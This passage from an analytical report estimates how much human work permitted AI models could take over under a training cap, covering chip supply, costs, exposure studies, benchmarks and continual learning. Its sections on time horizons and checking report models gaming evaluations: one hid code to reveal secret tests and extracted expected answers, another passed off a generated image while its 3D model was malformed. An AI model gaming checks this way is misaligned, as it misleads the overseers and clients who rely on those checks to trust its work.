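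Memory limits that supply. While an agent works, the chip has to store intermediate results for all the text the model has read, so long sessions with many documents fill its memory. Downing reports that demand from agents threatens to worsen an existing memory shortage. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* reports that the four largest designers of AI chips already took over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory supply in 2025, measured by value, so chipmakers can't easily solve the shortage by outbidding other industries.

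Smaller models could make up for some of the shortage. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a shortage of computing power need not leave ordinary users with worse AI, because cheaper models will quickly match today's best. That would be less certain under MIRI's agreement, because its limits on research would slow the search for more efficient methods and chips, although developers could still distil existing models.

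The coalition could also use its power to limit chip production. If it held yearly production at the 2026 level, the number of chips would still rise, but by a roughly constant amount each year instead of multiplying. Of all the agreement's provisions, this would probably do the most to limit the number of AI workers.

### What the work costs

Epoch AI estimated that a one-hour debugging task cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5 in 2025, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. The cost of a given result has since fallen sharply. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for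 $0.0004 a question.

The strongest agents are still expensive, however. Li and Bye calculate that using a fifth of the projected computing for paid work at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If that range corresponds to the 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5, an agent costs about $50 an hour to run. This is close to a skilled worker's pay, although an agent may do several hours of human work in that time. A company would save the most by using cheaper models for tasks they can do well enough.

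Prices would probably fall more slowly under a cap. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of ability drops 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. With no stronger models arriving, the slower rate would eventually apply to every level of ability. Even at that rate, a $50 job would cost about 50 cents after three years. Research limits might slow the decline further, and one reader of the article suspected that investors are subsidising today's prices.

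Benchmark prices also leave out much of the cost of finishing real work. Another reader pointed out that a company also pays for failed attempts, scaffolding, checks, and the person who approves the output before it goes to a customer. The reader expected that total to fall far more slowly than 13-fold a year. At the insurer, the handler who approves a settlement could soon cost many times more than the model that drafted it, and the firm would then have a reason to stop asking for her approval.

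## How much work is estimated to be within AI's reach

Cheap copies of a model can replace people only in work the model can do. Economists usually measure this work as "exposure", and their estimates for the United States range from 11.7% of wages to 57% of working hours. Much of this range comes from differences in what researchers chose to count, so a higher estimate doesn't necessarily reflect more capable AI.

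### Rating jobs task by task

Most estimates start from O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in about a thousand occupations. Researchers rate whether AI could do each task or speed it up, and average the ratings within each job. They then combine the job averages, weighting each by how many people hold the job or what those people earn.

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) developed the approach that later studies of language models followed. They assessed whether a model could at least halve the time a person needs for each of 19,265 tasks, with no loss of quality. A task was labelled E0 if a model couldn't, E1 if a chatbot could unaided, and E2 if a model could only with extra software built around it. People experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models produced one set of labels, and an early version of GPT-4 produced another.

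Suppose a claims handler spends 10 hours a week writing to customers (E1), 20 hours checking claims against the insurer's records (E2, because the model would need a connection to those records) and 10 hours inspecting damaged homes (E0). Weighted by hours, her exposure is 25% if only E1 counts, 75% if E2 counts in full, and 50% if E2 counts half, as in Eloundou and colleagues' preferred measure.

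Across all occupations, Eloundou and colleagues found about 15% of tasks directly exposed to language models. With added software, the share rose to 47% according to human labels and 56% according to GPT-4's. Roughly 70% of the exposure therefore depended on software around the model, and a training cap would still let people build most of that software. The researchers expected the economic effect of language models to keep growing even if the development of new capabilities stopped immediately.

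These labels are opinions about what a model could do, and nobody tested a model on the tasks. The human raters knew language models well but mostly didn't know the occupations. On the half-weight measure, the human raters and GPT-4 agreed only about two-thirds of the time.

### How much credit to give unbuilt software

Economists were still using the 2023 ratings in 2026, although models had improved enormously. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) produced new ratings for current systems. They had seven downloadable models rate 18,796 tasks, assuming that a worker has an AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. For each task, the models also read related recent news and research and had to identify the step that takes up most of the time. The researchers then weighted the models' ratings to fit what people were using Claude for, and weighted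 the tasks by the time workers spend on them.

The total fell even though AI had improved. The adjusted index puts 30.1 million US workers, or 23%, in jobs with exposure above 50%, compared with 36.2 million on the 2023 ratings. Six of the seven models rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had. But they rated only 12% to 24% of tasks as coming within reach with extra software or the ability to interpret images, compared with 41% for GPT-4.

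The estimated number of workers in highly exposed jobs ranges from 8.6 million if that class gets no weight to 45 million if it gets full weight. Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot determine the right weight, because it expresses how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today.

A low weight seems sensible for a forecast of next year. But a cap might last for decades, which would give companies plenty of time to build the software, so the 45 million figure is probably the better guide. That is about a third of the workers in the index. The other two-thirds would still be in jobs where at least half of the work is outside AI's reach on this measure. The index may be too low, though, because adjusting the ratings to Claude use favours the most cautious of the seven models. Nearly a quarter of the tasks for which people were measurably using Claude were rated as having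 no exposure, mostly because AI could help with a document but couldn't halve the time for the whole task.

The re-estimate also changed which jobs look exposed. Estimated exposure fell from 96% to 21% for court reporters and rose from 53% to 86% for paralegals. In the highest-paid fifth of the workforce, 38% work in highly exposed jobs, compared with 0.5% in the lowest-paid fifth. If permitted models erode human influence through work, the first people affected may therefore be those in law, finance and analysis, who have more say than most over what institutions do.

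### Why the totals range from 12% to 57%

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest of the well-known totals: 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. The project, run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, catalogued more than 13,000 existing AI tools. The researchers used a language model to infer which job skills each tool covers, then added up the wages people earn for using those skills. Technology jobs, where AI use is most visible, come to only 2.2%.

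The index is low partly because it leaves out robots and counts only finished products. But it also counts a skill as exposed if a tool has demonstrated it in a single setting, which raises it. Chopra and colleagues therefore describe the index as maximum exposure in one place and as a conservative estimate in another. They also checked their method against where people use Claude. When they sorted the American states into three groups by each measure, 69% of the states fell into the same group both times. But that check used the figures for technology jobs, so it offers little support for the 11.7%.

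*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), from the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, gives the highest total. It estimates that existing technology could in theory automate activities that fill 57% of US working hours, with software agents accounting for 44 points and robots for 13. Its "agents" include any machine that does nonphysical work, whether or not it uses AI, and it counts technology that has worked only in a laboratory.

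Yee and colleagues classify about two-thirds of working hours as nonphysical, and say that roughly a third of those hours draw on social and emotional skills that are mostly beyond AI. The remaining nonphysical hours make up 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%, of all hours, which matches the agents' share. The estimate thus seems to treat nearly all desk work that doesn't need those skills as automatable. A much higher estimate would be hard to reach without AI that could counsel, negotiate and manage people.

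Physical work leaves more room for growth, since thirteen points is a little over a third of the hours that require physical ability. Most humanoid robots run for only two to four hours on a charge, and Yee and colleagues think the price of an advanced, safe model would have to fall from $150,000–$500,000 to about $20,000–$50,000 before companies bought them on a large scale. A training cap would not prevent better batteries or cheaper motors, and MIRI's draft exempts some research on industrial automation.

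Another weakness of task lists is that they describe work as companies organise it now. Yee and colleagues expect the largest gains to come from redesigning whole workflows. At an insurer, for instance, a model might save a claims handler time on a letter asking for photographs of a damaged kitchen. If customers uploaded the photographs with their claims, nobody would need to write the letter. Redesign could also remove tasks that raters had marked as unexposed.

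Some exposure scores can't be read as a share of work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven measures. One of them started from a survey that asked 2,000 people online which human abilities various AI applications could be used for. Its creators rescaled the scores so that the average occupation scores zero. A score of one means that an occupation is more exposed than most, but it doesn't measure how many hours of work AI could do.

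### Asking experienced workers to grade the results

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) turned more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks into about 12,000 written examples and gave each one to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the work then gave the answers over 60,000 grades on a nine-point scale. A 7 meant that the answer met the minimum standard and a manager could use it without edits. An 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better.

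Across all the models, 60% of answers earned at least a 7, 49.7% at least an 8, and 27% a 9. An employer who insists on better than average work (a 9) would find fewer than half as many usable answers as one who accepts the minimum (a 7). But the best models were improving quickly. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, their success rate at the minimum standard rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

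The title refers to two ways AI might advance. In the "crashing waves" picture, which METR's tests on software tasks support, a model nearly always succeeds at tasks below a certain length and nearly always fails at much longer ones, so a somewhat better model can suddenly do a new batch of tasks. In the "rising tide" picture, success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, and each new model does a little better on all of them.

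Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide. Pooling all the models, they fitted this equation for the chance *p* that an answer meets the minimum standard:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes the task takes a person)

This gives 68% for a ten-minute task and still 55% for one of 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. The slope in METR's data is about four times as steep. Mertens and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the kind of work, because METR's tasks tend to have definite right answers. That seems plausible, since a program with one bad error may not run at all, while a report with a weak paragraph may still be usable.

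If AI advances in waves, a freeze would split work fairly cleanly, with machines doing short tasks and people doing long ones. If it advances like a tide, permitted models would do acceptable work most of the time on nearly every kind of text task, and a task's length would do little to predict which attempts would fail. Almost every desk job would then be affected, but companies would still need people to catch the failures.

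The failure rate at the moment of the freeze would therefore matter a good deal. Mertens and colleagues found that it halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continued, the best models would now fail at about 20% of tasks, and by 2030 they would fail at only 3% to 12%. The researchers call this a fast scenario because it assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace. A training cap is meant to prevent that, although post-training and scaffolding could still lower the failure rate.

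These percentages apply only to selected tasks. GPT-4 first screened out tasks where a language model would save less than 10% of the time needed. Answers were limited to 700 words, and each prompt contained all the necessary information, so the models never had to find a missing file or call a customer back. Whole freelance projects, like those in the Remote Labor Index, are a harder test.

High exposure also doesn't mean AI does the work well. Legal occupations had the lowest success rate of any group, 49.8%, although Mouchel and colleagues rate them among the most exposed. Repair and maintenance had the highest, 69%, but only because the study tested that group's paperwork and excluded the repairs themselves.

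### From possible to profitable

A company may decide against automating a task even if AI can do it well. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu allowed for this in an estimate of how much AI would raise productivity. About 20% of tasks, weighted by their share of the economy, were exposed, and about 23% of those would be profitable to automate:

0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6% of tasks

The last step multiplies this 4.6% by the average cost saving. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), an analysis for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, estimates the saving in labour costs at about 25%. If labour makes up 60% of the cost of these tasks (an assumption for illustration), the total saving is 25% × 60%, or 15%, and productivity rises by 4.6% × 15%, or about 0.7%.

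Arnon repeated the calculation with 40% of the economy exposed, double Acemoglu's figure. Both economists used the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who had also sorted tasks by how much of each one AI could complete. The doubling came almost entirely from reading the scoring scale differently. Eloundou and colleagues had given a score of 0.5 to the category of tasks of which AI could do 50% to 90%. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do exactly half of such a task and left the category out. Arnon went back to the original definition, counted those tasks at 70%, and gave more weight to the category above.

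The table runs the chain with each estimate, keeping the 23% and the 15% fixed.

| Exposure estimate | Share exposed | Exposed and profitable to automate | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra and colleagues, share of wages | 11.7% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Acemoglu | 20% | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| Arnon | 40% | 9.2% | 1.4% |
| Yee and colleagues, agents only, share of hours | 44% | 10.1% | 1.5% |
| Yee and colleagues, agents and robots, share of hours | 57% | 13.1% | 2.0% |

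The comparison is rough, since a share of hours differs from a share of wages or of the economy. Still, if the 23% is right, even the highest estimate leaves AI doing only about an eighth of all work. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the calculation leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. Arnon's version also omits new products and any effect of AI on innovation.

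The third column matters more than the fourth for human influence. If an insurer gives a task to AI, its staff lose that task whether the insurer saves 5% or 50%. A large transfer of work can therefore produce only a small gain in productivity.

The 23% is the weakest number in the chain because it comes from a study of computer vision (AI that interprets images), not language models. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined which vision tasks companies could profitably automate. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* reports that 80% of these tasks could technically be automated. Only 23%, measured by pay, were also worth automating after counting the cost of adapting a system to each business.

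*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, found an even lower share. Across 420 vision tasks, it estimated that companies acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work accounting for about 11% of the pay attached to those tasks. Most of the saving came from partial automation, in which the AI does some of a task and a person does the rest. Making a good system nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than making it good, so it is often cheaper to keep someone for the difficult cases. If 40% is exposed and 11% of that is worth automating, the result is 4.4%, almost exactly the figure Acemoglu started with.

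That share rises sharply when many companies use one system. Suppose it costs $1 million to build a model that assesses hail damage from photographs, and a small insurer would save $50,000 a year by using it. On its own, the insurer would need 20 years to recover the cost. If a hundred insurers split the bill, each would pay $10,000 and recover it in about ten weeks. Companies already share general-purpose language models in this way, and can often adapt one with written instructions. The share of language work worth automating is therefore probably well above 11%.

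A training cap would slow growth in the share of work that AI can do, because no stronger models would arrive. It would have much less effect on the share of that work that is profitable to automate, because permitted models would keep getting cheaper to use and software firms would keep adapting them to particular trades. If 40% of the economy stayed exposed to AI while the profitable share rose from 23% to 60%, the work worth automating would grow from 9% to 24% of the economy without any new frontier model. But Li and colleagues expect many tasks to stay only partly automated, and a cap might prolong this because firms could no longer improve accuracy in the easiest way, by waiting for a better model.

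### Whole jobs and who decides

Even a very high exposure score doesn't mean a job will disappear. Arnon estimates that AI could do all the work in only about 1% of US jobs, but between 90% and 99% of it in more than a quarter. In those jobs, the remaining work might be a bottleneck that keeps each person employed, or it might be so small that one person could do it for ten former colleagues.

Averages also don't show the order in which people do their tasks. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) points out that two occupations with the same exposure may fare differently if the exposed tasks in one are consecutive. An employer could hand all of those tasks to AI at once. If every second task needs a person, someone has to keep checking the AI's work and passing it on.

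Exposure is an even poorer guide to who makes the decisions, because most decisions take very little time. A claims handler might spend an hour assembling a file and thirty seconds choosing what to pay. If AI assembled the file, it would do over 99% of the work and she would still decide every claim, whereas if it only chose the payment, it would do less than 1% of the work but she would lose her influence over the customer. The ratings are also not very reliable for tasks of this kind. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that both their human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks where rules or custom call for human judgement, such as making decisions.

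## How permitted models perform on whole pieces of work

Exposure estimates rely on opinions about what AI could do. A more direct test is to give a model a complete job that someone once paid for and see whether a client would accept the result. On the best-known test of this kind, the top score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Top scores on other tests of professional work range from about 20% to 74%, largely because the tests measure different things.

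### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues gathered 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voiceover. Another supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few jobs were very large.

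An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and works without help. People compare its work with the professional's. The agent passes if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it. Its automation rate is the share of projects it passes. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a results page from one of the test's two developers, three evaluators vote on each project the agent submits and agree about 94% of the time.

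The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, jobs that involve talking to customers, jobs whose results take a long time to appear, and work that evaluators can't easily judge in a web browser, such as back-end web development. Excluding back-end development probably lowers the scores, because models are good at it, but excluding customer contact may raise them.

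In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects. Scale Labs found poor quality in 46% of the failures, including childlike drawings, and missing or unfinished parts in 36%. In 15%, parts of the work didn't match, such as two views of a house that showed different designs. Agents did best at sound effects, logos, written reports and finding data.

By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had passed 6.3% of the index's projects, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Fable 5's score covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers could finish the other 22. If it had failed all 22, it would have scored 14.6%. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, which co-developed the index, now puts the score at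 15.8%.

The test conditions had also changed. Agents in the first round had one hour and at most $30 of computing per project. In July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The testers also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The critic inspected each delivery as a demanding client would and sent it back until the work passed or the money ran out.

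MIRI's agreement would probably leave all of these improvements legal. It is hard to tell how much of the rise came from them, because the Center for AI Safety published no scores for older models in the new set-up. But Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of software around both, so the model itself matters a lot.

The larger budgets also reduce the AI's cost advantage. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 on every project, it would have spent about $950 per project passed ($150 ÷ 0.158), more than the average project cost when a professional did it. The real figure was lower because the testers set the limit high enough for most projects to finish within it.

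The latest jump came on November 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that it scored 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The top score has doubled about every three months since the index began, although it can double only once more before nearing 100%. The starting date of a training cap therefore matters a great deal. A freeze in October 2025 would have left institutions with models that passed one project in forty, whereas a freeze now would leave them with one that passes two in five.

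At a pass rate of 41%, trying the AI first can save substantial human time. Suppose a client spends an hour checking the AI's delivery and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. For a project that takes a person 11.5 hours, the expected human time is 1 + (1 − pass rate) × 11.5 hours. At a pass rate of 2.5% this is 12.2 hours, so hiring the freelancer straight away takes less human time. At 15.8% it is 10.7 hours, and at 41.3% it is 7.8, a saving of a third. The client still has to check every delivery because nobody knows beforehand which ones will pass.

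### Why other tests give different results

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the index with two other tests. One is OpenAI's GDPval, for which experts wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly involving research and writing. In one task, a supervisor at an investigation firm has to combine two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. An average task takes a professional about seven hours. Experts compare the AI's work with the professional's and choose the better one. In February 2026, they preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work 60% of the time and called it a tie another 14%, which gives a score of 74%. Models have improved since then, so the best would presumably score higher today.

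The other test, APEX-Agents, has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Experts need only about two hours for each, but the best model in February scored 30%.

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on long computer tasks across several programs and websites, including an imitation of an insurer's claims site. Opus 4.8 fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks, but scored 54.8% with credit for partial success (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*).

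| Test | Kind of work | Typical time for a person | How testers judge success | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, many of them visual | 11.5 hours (median) | People compare the result with a professional's | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| GDPval | Research, writing and office documents | 7 hours (average) | Experts choose between AI and human work | 74% (February 2026) |
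| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 2 hours (average) | An AI checks the answer against a list of facts | 30% (February 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks across several programs | 1.6 hours (median) | The task must end in the right state | 20.6% (mid-2026) |

Different dates alone don't explain the gap between benchmarks, because a single model's scores also vary. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 30% on APEX-Agents, and Brand and Burnham thought it might beat 74% on GDPval. The time a person needs to do the tasks can't explain the gap either, since models did much better on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on APEX-Agents' two-hour tasks.

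Visual work explains a good part of the gap. Evaluators have to be able to judge Remote Labor Index projects by looking or listening, so the projects lean towards design, video and 3D models, where AI is weaker than with text. The tools may hold AI back further. For example, Photoshop doesn't run on the agents' Linux desktops, so they have to use a less capable program.

Models also do better when a brief contains everything they need and nothing else, as in GDPval's tasks. In APEX-Agents, the files a model needs are mixed with duplicates and documents from unrelated projects, which is closer to an ordinary office. But the task writers also deliberately made the questions harder, so the extra files may not explain the whole difference in scores. In OSWorld 2.0, agents had the most trouble when they had to keep track of many items, resolve conflicting information or adapt to changed instructions.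 A claims handler has to do all three when a customer sends a second, different account of how a kitchen flooded.

Scores also depend on how good the work must be to count as acceptable. An advertisement with one broken scene fails on the Remote Labor Index, but a marketing manager might be glad to have it as a draft. An employer might also accept work somewhat worse than a professional's if it costs a tenth as much. Institutions may therefore hand over more work than the index suggests. GDPval, however, may overstate how much of that work a model could do in a real office.

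### How long a task models can handle

METR measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts (tdo, 2025), gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

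An employer would usually want better odds than that. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length reduces the odds of success by the same factor. Drawing that curve through GPT-5's two figures gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the range where the data are informative, but it shows how a model can often finish a two-hour task and still be too unreliable to do short ones unsupervised.

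Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled every four months. As a rough projection, four doublings since GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 would bring the horizon to about 37 hours at 50% success, nearly 7 hours at 80% and 8 minutes at 99%, if the shape of the curve stayed the same.

Measuring the time horizon has become harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffolding.

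*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covers much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving quickly at work that a computer can check but were weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links this gap to reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can immediately check whether an answer is right.

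Time horizons also describe only some kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index, AI's pass rate rises slightly with project length. A model may produce in minutes a piece of digital art that would take a person hours, yet be unable to transcribe a short piece of music. Mertens and colleagues' text tasks fell between these projects and METR's software tasks, with success declining slowly as tasks got longer. METR's figures are therefore a good guide to software work, but not to how much of an insurer's or an architect's work a model could do.

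### How errors add up and when checking helps

If a model gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of success is *p*^*n*, which falls as the job gets longer.

| Accuracy on each step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

By this calculation, an improvement from 95% to 99% more than doubles the number of 20-step claims that a model can settle correctly. A modest gain in accuracy can also let a model do much longer jobs, which may be one reason METR's horizons have grown so fast.

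But the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. Suppose a model gets every step right in 95% of claims and every step wrong in the other 5%, because they involve a type of policy it doesn't understand. Its accuracy on each step is still 95%, but it settles 95% of claims correctly, not 36%. Something like this may be happening on the Remote Labor Index. Independent mistakes would make longer projects fail more often, but the kind of work seems to matter more there than the number of steps.

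Checking changes the numbers as well. Suppose a check catches a share *c* of wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and the model repeats a step until it passes. If the model makes a mistake on a share *e* of steps, the share that remains wrong is:

*e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*)

If a model makes mistakes on 5% of steps, a check that catches 90% of them raises its chance of finishing a 20-step task with no uncorrected mistakes from 36% to 90%. For code, a test can catch that many and cost almost nothing to run, but checking a bathroom design may take nearly as much skill as producing it.

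The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which proved unreliable. The center adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models' work, then used it on newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, but people passed only 6.25%, so people would have rejected at least 65% of the work the judge accepted. For Opus 4.8, the share was at least 56%. An agent that relied on this judge as its critic would often stop working too early.

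Retrying helps most with mistakes that a model makes only some of the time. Suppose a model answers 95% of a set of questions correctly on a single try, but answers only 80% correctly on all five tries. If it always failed on the same questions, the second figure would also be 95%. Many of its mistakes must therefore happen on some tries and not others, and taking the most common of the five answers could remove some of them. This would help much less with a consistent weakness, such as difficulty reading images.

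Repeating a step also works only if the mistake hasn't taken effect yet. An insurer can discard a bad draft letter, but rerunning a model won't recover money it has already paid to the wrong customer.

Cheating is a worse problem for checkers, because the agent produces something that passes the check without doing the work. On the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed, and a reviewer had to open the 3D file to notice. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted an expected answer instead of working it out.

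Even a low rate of cheating would matter at scale. If a model cheated on 1% of claims, an insurer that settled 10,000 a year would have about 100 that looked properly handled but weren't. MIRI's agreement would not address this, because it sets no reliability standard for existing models.

### Which work models can finish unaided

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), a researcher tried to automate the organization's own work by giving AI agents three tasks that staff had done. These tasks are less artificial than benchmark tasks.

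The first was to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model with more than forty settings. Claude Code produced a working page, but it lacked some features, and many of its predictions differed widely from the original's. The second was to write an article from survey results. Even after about forty comments from the researcher, Claude Opus 4.5's article had so many small errors that starting again would have been easier. The third was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two hours. ChatGPT's agent moved the main text to one of them but made up the footnotes.

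Copying an article is the least skilled of the three tasks, and the agents arguably did worst at it. The researcher noted that METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon would be three to eight minutes. The researcher gave each task a 5% to 10% chance that AI would be able to do it by the end of 2026.

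Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including those two newer ones, on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its general index of AI ability. A research institute's work is probably harder than most office work, so these results are weaker evidence about routine jobs.

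The same models can do very hard work when a computer can check every step. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models took 30 hours to turn the famously difficult proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can verify. The proof checker rejected each failed attempt at a step, so the agents lost only computing time and could try again, but very little office work can be checked this way.

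Current models can finish much work in text, code and data unaided, provided that the brief contains what they need and a reliable check can catch mistakes before they do harm. At an insurer, this would include sorting incoming claims, writing software to move records between systems, and paying small claims that meet a written rule. Models can also complete a growing share of design and media projects to a professional standard, but so far a person has to pick out the good ones. They remain unreliable at long tasks across several programs and at work where success is a matter of judgement. A disputed flood claim involves both, so leaving one entirely to a model would carry a substantial risk of a wrong decision.

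Brand and Burnham expect that even models with very high scores on these tests would mostly shift professionals' time from producing work to planning it, assigning it to AI and checking the results.

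## Whether a model that does not learn on the job can replace an employee

Benchmarks test how well a model does a job it has not seen before, but employees also get better at a job by doing it. A claims handler learns which repair firms inflate their quotes and what her manager wants to see in a file. A model doesn't learn this way, because its weights, the internal numbers set during training, don't change while it works. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. People who disagree about what would happen if AI progress stopped disagree most directly about whether employers could manage without continual learning.

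### Two forecasts for a halt in progress

Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken made the bolder forecast in a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* Bricken said that even if AI progress stalled completely, AI should take over white-collar tasks within five years, because it is fairly easy to collect data on each job. Douglas agreed that existing algorithms were good enough, given the right data. Developers might have to teach a model every task separately, but the salaries at stake are large enough that this would still be worth the money.

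Their confidence came from reinforcement learning, which had recently brought models to expert level in competitive programming and mathematics. Office work rarely has correct answers to check against, but Douglas argued that longer projects can be easier to score because they have visible results, such as whether a website stays up and whether people like it. A model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from such results, so developers would first train it on records of people at work, and Douglas imagined using "every screen in America" for this.

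Patel disagreed in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that June. He estimated that if AI progress stopped immediately, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, including one that rewrote automatic transcripts for readability, and he rated the models five out of ten at such tasks. The bigger problem was that they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite a transcript, but it couldn't learn his preferences over time, so he still hired a person.

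Users can write better instructions, but Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing notes for the next student, who has never played. No student would learn to play by reading the notes, however good they became.

Both forecasts are informed guesses, and even Patel's allows for large job losses. If white-collar workers are roughly the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, a loss of just under 25% would be nearly 25 million jobs. His estimate was also about the models of June 2025. The top score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% to 41.3% since October 2025, so a cap imposed now would leave much better models in use.

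### What can stand in for learning

In Snorkel AI's published talk *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Berkeley doctoral student Parth Asawa described roughly three ways developers have tried to let a model benefit from experience. They can keep past work in the text the model reads, store notes outside the model, or update its weights.

Models do learn from their context, the text they can read at once. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad until he had rewritten several paragraphs himself. They then became useful, but the model lost this understanding when the session ended. Never ending the session wouldn't solve the problem. Another reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, who had worked on long contexts for almost three years, pointed out that contexts are too short and too expensive, and that extra examples soon stop helping. Epoch AI estimates an hour of human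 thought at 30,000 tokens, so a context of a million tokens would hold about 33 hours, less than a working week.

Notes can last for years and are easy to keep, but someone has to decide what to write down, and much skill is hard to put into words. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid improvements Patel had worked out with it because its summary of the session left out the reasons for them. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested putting the reason in a code comment, where the model would see it again. This should work for specific facts, but probably less well for a sense of which sentences sound right.

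Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, changes a model's weights. The model can then pick up habits that nobody has described, without using space in its context. But fine-tuning usually needs many examples or a dependable way to score attempts. It also happens in batches, so the model learns nothing from a mistake until the next training run. New training can also weaken older abilities.

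### How much current systems learn from experience

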